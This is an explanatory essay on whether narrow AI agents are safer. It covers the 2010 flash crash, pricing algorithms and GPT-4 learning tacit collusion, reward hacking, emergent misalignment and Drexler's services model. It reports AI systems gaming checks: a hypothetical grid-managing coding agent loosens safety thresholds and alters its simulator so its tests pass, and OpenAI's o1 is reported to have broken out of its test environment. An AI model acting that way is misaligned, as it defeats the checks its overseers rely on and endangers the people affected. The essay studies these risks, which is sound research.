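Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT in December 2025 that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and in the January incident five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week that autumn, so the 12 citations over seven weeks come to roughly one per million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. A fair comparison would count illegal passes per stopped bus, for robotaxis and for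 people on the same streets. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give the figures.

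## What happens when many narrow agents interact

Some failures appear only when several agents interact. Suppose four shuttles reach a crossroads at the same moment, each programmed to give way to the vehicle on its right. Each has a vehicle on its right, so none moves. Each shuttle would pass its tests alone, and each is following its rule correctly even in the jam. The collision-avoidance fault that arose only among three aircraft was the same kind of failure.

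Prices can rise uncontrollably for a similar reason. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and a book that started at $100 would pass $20 million on the 52nd round. Either rule produces a stable price when the rival's price is fixed, so testing one program alone would not have revealed the problem.

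### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, and most had recovered within half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC oversees contracts such as the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

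Investors were already nervous that day. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall, so it set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. An earlier sale of the same size, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

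| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
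| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The selling rule used trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Volume usually is such a sign, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before someone decides to keep it. If V is the volume in one minute, the next minute's volume is

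V(next) = B + 0.09 × m × V

Volume settles at 1.1 times B when m = 1, 1.8 times B when m = 5, and ten times B when m = 10. Above m = 11 it never settles, and the program sells faster and faster in response to trading that its own sales set off. The real market was more complicated than this calculation, but it had the same feedback loop.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together, these fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, so the traders could have absorbed about 90 seconds of its selling. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further.

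Kirilenko and colleagues found no sign that the fast traders' programs changed their behaviour during the crash. Their buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes as on the three days before. A test of one of these programs on those earlier days would have shown the same behaviour without a crash.

Other traders spread the fall to the stock exchanges by buying cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares. Such trading is normally useful because it keeps prices in different markets in line. Each program did roughly what its owner wanted, and no program's objective penalized disorder in the market as a whole.

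### What the five-second pause did

The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, which was then about half a per cent. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new price. The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders before trading resumed.

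The recovery was incomplete at first. According to the futures industry association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. The pause covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

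The pause may not have ended the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in a large share fund had become increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The pause and the labelling happened too close together to separate their effects by timing alone.

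### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the conditions behind the crash by *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Under a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced, he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. His admission shows that he broke the law that day, but not that he caused the crash.

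Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that he did. His orders were far from the current price, and they found that such orders had little or no relationship with later price movements. Their data fit the regulators' explanation that a large, badly executed sale hit a nervous market. However, they cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders, because outsiders don't have access to those programs.

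In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), Bart Zhou Yueshen puts more emphasis on the links between markets. He and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same shares on different exchanges diverged before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. The mutual fund company then had to sell in a market cut off from many potential buyers. They estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so its selling rule harmed even the company itself.

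CME Group (2015), the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, maintains that the futures market did not cause the crash, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Apart from a possible data fault, none of the explanations requires a program to have malfunctioned in the way Knight Capital's did. The sale was probably necessary for the crash but not sufficient, since the same program might have finished without incident in a calm market with many buyers.

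### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Firms collude when they keep prices high instead of competing, usually by secret agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn to do this without an agreement. It simulated a market where customers tend to prefer the cheaper product, and gave each firm a learning program whose only reward was that firm's profit. The programs could see past prices but could not message each other.

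Each program used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with a score Q(s, a) for choosing price a in situation s. In the main version, s was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices and two firms, there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated one score:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

α sets how fast the program learns, γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the highest score available in the next situation s′. The program usually picked the price with the highest score but sometimes tried one at random, doing so less often as training went on.

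The programs consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price. A monopolist would earn more than two competing firms, and the programs typically captured 70% to 90% of that extra profit. In one setting the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to find the benefit of undercutting. They forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and the two then returned to the high price over several rounds. The price war made the original cut unprofitable.

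An invented example with two petrol stations shows why punishment works. Each earns 20 a day at the high price. A station that undercuts earns 30 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn 5 a day during a price war before they return to the high price. With γ = 0.95 per day, a rival that responds the next day and fights for three days turns a gain of 10 into a net loss:

10 − 15 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ −31

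A program that maximized only today's profit would undercut its competitors' prices. The long planning horizon that helps the shuttle avoid collisions makes high prices stable in this market.

Testing one program alone would again be misleading. Against a rival whose price never changes, a profit-seeking program learns to undercut, which looks like healthy competition. It learns to avoid undercutting only when the rival can retaliate. Its objective counts what customers pay only as revenue, so nothing in its score discourages it from keeping prices high.

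### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for abrupt changes in stations' pricing behaviour. About 30% of stations showed sudden changes in several measures within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017.

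Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. A station might buy it because its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since headquarters is less likely to be responding to a single local market.

Adoption raised *margins*, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, it should also have helped stations without competitors. In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues reported that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. A trial at a single station would not have revealed this effect.

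The study does not show what the programs were doing. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have responded so quickly that undercutting was no longer profitable. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses the possibility that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel than to independent learning.

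### Do these results need special conditions?

Q-learning is so slow that the simulated firms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. If firms set one price an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Real markets also have changing demand, new competitors and more than 15 possible prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) add in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that high prices can result from programs that stop exploring too soon rather than from clever strategies.

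Firms can, however, train programs in simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues also found high prices when firms had different costs or faced uncertain demand, although the firms' profits fell as more joined. A separate article, *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), calls the risk real but says its seriousness is still hard to assess.

Language models weaken the objection about training time because they don't need to learn the market from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices, profits and its own notes, and was told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower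 price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above that level. The wording of an objective can therefore change how much customers pay, even when it doesn't mention cooperating with rivals.

This result comes from an older model in a simple market, and 300 rounds would take almost a year if prices were set daily. Still, it suggests that a firm could cause the problem by accident with a reasonable-looking instruction.

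Trading programs can learn to collude. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, 2025) simulated Q-learning traders with private information about an asset's value. The traders learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When there was little random trading by others, they held back because aggressive trading would trigger retaliation. When there was a lot, they learned from noisy results to avoid aggressive trades, which a ban on retaliation would not prevent.

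### Comparing the remedies

**Trading pauses** are a good response to crashes because they give buyers time to return. In the 2010 crash, the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by about 9%, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt because the threshold was 10%. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and again after 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020.

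The length of a pause and the threshold that triggers it need care. An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A halt can also hasten a fall if traders rush to sell before it starts. China abandoned its market-wide halts in January 2016, within a week of introducing them, amid concern about this effect. Pauses also don't help when prices stay high every day.

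**Speed limits** have different effects in financial markets and among petrol stations. An exchange can collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them together, so a trader gains little by being a microsecond faster. A limit on how often petrol stations can change prices delays retaliation. The table applies this to the earlier example.

| Rival responds after | Price war lasts | Gain from undercutting | Loss in the price war | Does undercutting pay? |
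|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 | 41 | No |
| 7 days | 3 days | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| 7 days | 21 days | 60 | 138 | No |

If rivals must wait a week to respond to a price cut, undercutting becomes worthwhile, but a longer price war cancels the benefit. A speed limit may therefore slow collusion without preventing it.

**Market rules** can forbid particular outcomes. US exchanges now keep trades in each share within a band around its recent price, which would have blocked the one-cent Accenture trades. Collusion is harder to forbid because competition law generally targets agreements, and programs that learn independently don't make any. A regulator could instead ban programs that punish rivals for cutting prices, but it would have to distinguish punishment from a firm matching a competitor's lower price, which customers want.

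Designers can look for these failures in advance by simulating the agents together. In the market simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of another flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones who trade on what a company is worth, which no test of a single trader could have shown. But firms keep their programs secret, so a regulator would probably have to run such simulations, and the results would be only as good as its collection of programs.

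Designers can also **add the collective outcome to each agent's objective**. If a shuttle waits at a junction for 60 seconds and holds up five vehicles behind it for as long, its own trip time records a delay of 60 seconds, while the road as a whole loses 360. One way to charge it for the difference is to give each agent the score

total result with the agent − total result without it

A difference reward scores a shuttle on how much it changes traffic at a junction, rather than on that day's traffic overall. Calculating it requires a simulation, since nobody can observe the same junction without the shuttle. An operator that owns every vehicle has good reason to use such a score, but a petrol station has little reason to add its customers' losses to its own objective, because it would give up profit while its rivals kept theirs.

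## Whether narrowing the objective lowers the risk

Penalizing a shuttle for the delays it causes other vehicles broadens its objective. Designers often hope to make an agent safer by doing the opposite, giving it a smaller job and scoring it on fewer things. A smaller job usually lowers the risk, but scoring fewer things often doesn't, because the agent can still affect whatever the score leaves out.

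### The case for smaller jobs

An objective with one term needs no weights and is easier to write correctly. In the traffic simulation described earlier, a language model wrote an accurate reward when it had to cover one outcome but a poor one when it had to cover two. An agent with few actions can also do less damage if its objective is wrong, though a faulty shuttle can still hit someone.

A small operating domain makes testing easier. Suppose engineers want to test the shuttle in every combination of weather, light, traffic and road surface, with ten settings for each. At one simulated minute per combination, the 10,000 tests take a week. If the shuttle also has to handle ten speed limits, ten types of road and ten sets of traffic laws, the tests take 19 years.

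In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies similar reasoning to very advanced AI. Researchers had often assumed that such AI would be a single agent able to do any task, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Drexler instead proposes many separate services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every skill, and other AI systems can help people develop new services. People could then have everything AGI offers without building one agent that can do every task.

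Engineers can test each component of such a system separately, reuse the reliable ones and control what information each receives. They can also have independently built systems check each other's work. All of this is harder with a single opaque agent, which might have an incentive to deceive its testers.

Drexler also argues that optimising a system more strongly for a bounded task constrains it more, because any computing it spends on something else is wasted. This fits real-time agents well, since a shuttle with 100 ms to choose an action has little time for anything except driving. But stronger optimisation does not protect against a wrong score for the task itself, as with the boat that circled the lagoon because doing so efficiently raised its assigned score.

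Drexler accepts that some combinations of services could behave in unexpected ways and that the same technology would make AGI easier to build. He says his approach mitigates the problem of controlling AGI but does not solve it.

### What happens to an outcome with no term

An agent will give up any amount of an outcome that its objective leaves out for the smallest gain in one that it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this causes serious harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent eventually has to reduce one to increase another.

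Their example is a program that recommends content, with four attributes. A version for the shuttle needs only two. Suppose passengers value speed x and comfort y equally, so the value of a trip is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the shuttle can achieve any combination for which

x² + y² ≤ 100

The reward counts only speed. The table shows what happens as the shuttle gets better at earning it.

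| Speed (the reward) | Comfort | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the reward and the value to passengers rise together, so early tests would look encouraging. The value peaks at about 14.1, when speed and comfort are equal, and then falls. Gaining the last point of speed lowers comfort by 4.4 points and leaves passengers worse off than at the start.

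Comfort ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens to every omitted attribute if the agent settles on a final state, so the harm depends on how low the minimum is. Suppose comfort could fall without limit, and each extra point of speed reduced it by twice as much as the one before. The first would reduce comfort by 1 point, the second by 2 and the third by 4, so ten extra points of speed would reduce it by 1,023.

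More generally, whichever attributes the objective covers, the value to people eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when trade-offs get steadily worse, as in these examples.

The result also depends on the attributes competing with each other. The shuttle can gain speed at the expense of comfort, cyclists' safety and other drivers' time, because its steering and braking affect all three, but not at the expense of the passengers' savings, which none of its actions affect. Restricting an agent's actions can therefore protect outcomes that its designers never thought to list.

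One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the agent to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. Any increase in its score would then be a real improvement. But the agent would have to know what those attributes were, and the same difficulty arises with penalties for side effects.

People can also change the objective while the agent works. In the example, they could reward speed until it reached about 7.1 and then stop the agent or change the reward. This works if the agent gives up comfort only when that increases speed, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the first condition, the agent could destroy a lot of comfort for almost no gain in speed, and the only plan sure to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

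The second assumption can easily fail for real-time agents. If rides become slightly rougher after a software update, the shuttle's operator has weeks to notice and correct the reward. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop their faulty trading software, and an operator would have only a second or two to stop the shuttle from hitting a pedestrian in front of it.

### When a simpler reward cannot mislead

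Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a simplified reward without any risk of making things worse. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J(π) < J(π′) under the proxy, but J(π) > J(π′) under the true reward

where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a policy that scores higher on it can never be worse in truth.

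"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. In such cases, a proxy can safely omit tasks as long as their total value is no more than that of the least valuable task it includes.

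The rule seems to let the shuttle's designers use a simple reward. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10 points, considerate driving 5 and a smooth ride 3. If the designers reward only completed trips, they leave out outcomes worth 8 points in total, less than the 10 for a trip. Any run that completes the trip is therefore better than any run that doesn't.

But real policies don't complete trips with certainty. The table compares two policies by their average scores.

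| Policy | Trips completed | Considerate and smooth | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | Always | 6 | 14 |
| Rough | 70% | Never | 7 | 7 |

The proxy gives the rough policy a higher score, although the careful one is twice as good. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act at random, a mismatch like this is always possible unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random, doesn't remove the problem.

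Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. As long as the policies on the list don't all behave identically, there is always a nontrivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. If the shuttle could choose only from 20 approved driving policies, its designers could check all 190 pairs for disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, though they would still need to know which policy in each pair was better.

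Skalse and colleagues conclude that if people's broad values are the true reward, a reward for one narrow task is a proxy for them and will be hackable. Designers would then have to either put broad human values into the reward, which may be impossible, or rely less on optimisation. The paper suggests imitation, constraints and quantilizers as possible alternatives.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking.

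Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use the less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies*. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse than the existing one. By this standard, the reward for completed trips is acceptable if the shuttle that maximises it serves people at least as well as its human drivers did. This is probably the more useful test for an operator, since it doesn't require the reward to rank policies that nobody will use.

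### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell an extremely capable agent about their preferences to make its objective safe. In their model, the objective scores only outcomes; a designer might, for example, reward a cure for cancer regardless of how the agent found it. The designers fix the objective before the agent learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score.

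The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between two baselines. One is the best policy that someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and do little harm. The other is a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the whole world to maximise a meaningless score.

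In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and learning whether one is safe reveals nothing about the others. The number of bits of information about people's preferences that the objective must contain is then at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

Here s is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is the required probability of a safe result, and p is the probability that the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to bring about that outcome, so the designers have to supply many alternatives.

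Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and the designers want a safe result 99% of the time. Raising the chance of a safe result from one in a million to 99% takes about 20 bits. If the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome, the objective needs a billion times as many, or about 20 billion bits (2.5 gigabytes).

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real case could require far more. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. Describing one outcome in full might take terabytes of data, and the designers might need millions or billions of these descriptions. The agent earns reward for preventing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator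 so that its code still passes. The designers can forbid both changes once they know about them, but there are too many other possibilities to list.

Limiting the agent's capability can avert the catastrophe and still produce something useful. In the paper's model, a limited agent maximises

λ × expected score − distance from the baseline policies

where λ sets how hard the agent pursues its score. At λ = 0, it behaves like the harmless but useless baseline. If λ is very large, it behaves like the unlimited agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, even if the designers can supply very little information, there is some objective and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the baseline. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. It does not tell designers how to find the right λ, and a limit that is too strict gives up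 much of the value that a capable agent could provide.

### Which assumptions the shuttle meets

A single-task controller meets only some of the assumptions behind this result. The table compares the shuttle with the coding agent on the electricity grid.

| Assumption | Shuttle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The objective scores only outcomes | Partly, since it can also limit speed and other actions | Largely: power cuts and test results |
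| Designers fix the objective in advance | During a trip, but they can change it between software releases | If nobody reviews its work and corrects the objective |
| The agent finds the best policy for its score | No | Not yet, but it has many more strategies available |
| Any particular outcome is very hard to bring about | Not if outcomes fall into broad groups | Yes, if small differences between outcomes matter |
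| One outcome reveals nothing about another | No: hitting a person is bad at every junction | No: a blackout is bad whatever caused it |
| An uninformed policy is fairly safe | Yes if it stays parked, no if it steers at random | Mostly, because random code rarely gets accepted |

The least realistic assumption for both systems is that we can learn nothing about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by grouping outcomes of equal value. They argue that the coding agent would still need an enormous specification, because a whole group could be as hard to reach as a single outcome.

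This is much less likely for the shuttle. A few broad groups of outcomes, such as "arrives safely", "stops safely on the way" and "hits someone", cover most of what matters, and a competent shuttle can usually reach a safe one. If p is 0.9 and 30% of the groups are safe, the formula gives a minimum of less than 2 bits. The designers would need far more to weigh speed against comfort, but the argument that they need an impossible amount no longer applies.

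The shuttle also differs from the model in that incompetence can make it dangerous. A heavy vehicle that steers at random can kill people, and a shuttle with worse vision will notice pedestrians later. Designers should therefore limit the shuttle's speed, route and actions, and make its perception as good as they can.

Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to systems that stop learning before anyone uses them. Such a system no longer searches for ways to raise its score, but some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

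### Pressure to give agents more power

Even if narrow agents are safer, their owners may have good commercial reasons to give them wider powers. Gwern Branwen argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to the proposal that AI should only provide information, as a route planner does, and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

One of Branwen's arguments is that human supervision limits speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In his example, a person supervising a trading program takes half the time, so speeding up the program can at most double the firm's speed. If a shuttle needed a remote assistant's approval, the assistant would take 15 seconds and the computer 0.1. A rival that did without the assistant would decide about 150 times as fast.

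Branwen also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to compute. It can also just answer questions when that works best, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as a system that only gives advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because customers want them, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents anyway.

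These arguments are stronger against requiring human approval for every action, which would make a shuttle useless, than against restricting which actions an agent can take. A trading program can be limited to buying and selling and still act in microseconds without approval. A program that chooses its own training examples doesn't need access to a bank account.

Competition can still widen an agent's operating domain. The operator of the shuttle would earn more if the shuttle could drive faster, serve more routes and run in worse weather, and each extension would bring situations that the original tests didn't cover. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to continue.

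### Narrow training of a general model

Drexler's argument is easiest to apply when each service has its own specialised system. Developers now often start with a large general model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Several services built from the same model may therefore share most of their abilities and faults, even if each appears to do a single job.

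Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. When this makes the model misbehave on a wide range of unrelated questions, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on recordings of drivers who cut in and ignore pedestrians. The company might expect only aggressive driving, but the model could also start giving passengers harmful advice.

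In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that learned the task at least as well but behaved better on other questions. They found no strong example.

They also compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions had moderate to high overlap. This suggests that the training altered something the models use for many purposes, though it does not prove that this caused the bad answers.

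The misbehaviour varied from question to question. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the scores after narrow training from the original model's internal activity on the same questions. Developers might be able to use such predictions to decide what to test most carefully, but they would still have to test the fine-tuned model itself, because its scores usually differed from the original model's.

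The failed search covered different schedules for only one task, so containing the effect may still be possible. The study measured answers to questions rather than control of a vehicle, and it does not show that fine-tuning on careful driving would cause the same problem. But it gives designers a reason to test a fine-tuned model outside its task as well as on it. For the shuttle, they could ask the model the same set of questions unrelated to driving before and after each round of training.

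A small network trained from scratch to drive has no unrelated abilities for the training to disturb. Designers can also use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one. Drexler lists this as a way to limit how much information a system contains, but designers would have to check that the smaller model had not also copied the larger model's faults.

Giving a general agent a bounded task does not guarantee that it will stay within those bounds. For example, *If Anyone Builds It* reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

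### Which sense of "narrow" each argument concerns

The arguments for and against narrow agents mostly concern different kinds of narrowness.

| Argument | Kind of narrowness | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| A short objective is easier to write | Outcomes scored | Lowers it if nothing important is missing |
| A small job is easier to test | Actions and operating domain | Lowers it |
| Drexler: use many bounded services | Mainly actions and operating domain | Lowers it, apart from errors in each task's score |
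| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: the agent sacrifices omitted attributes | Outcomes scored | Raises it if the agent can gain by harming them |
| Skalse and colleagues: simplified rewards are usually hackable | Outcomes scored | Raises it unless the agent has few policies to choose from |
| Marklund and colleagues: limit capability | Mainly actions, and possibly planning horizon | Lowers it if the baseline is safe |
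| Branwen: competition favours agents | Actions | Makes narrowness hard to maintain |
| Emergent misalignment | None of the four, since only the training is narrow | May raise it outside the task |

None of these arguments is mainly about the planning horizon. A short horizon would make it harder for an agent to carry out a long scheme, such as altering a simulator to hide unsafe code, but the shuttle still needs a horizon long enough to cover its stopping time.

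The shuttle's designers should therefore restrict its actions and operating domain but score every important outcome those actions can affect. This is much more practical for a shuttle than for a general agent, because steering, accelerating and braking on one route can harm people in only a limited number of ways.
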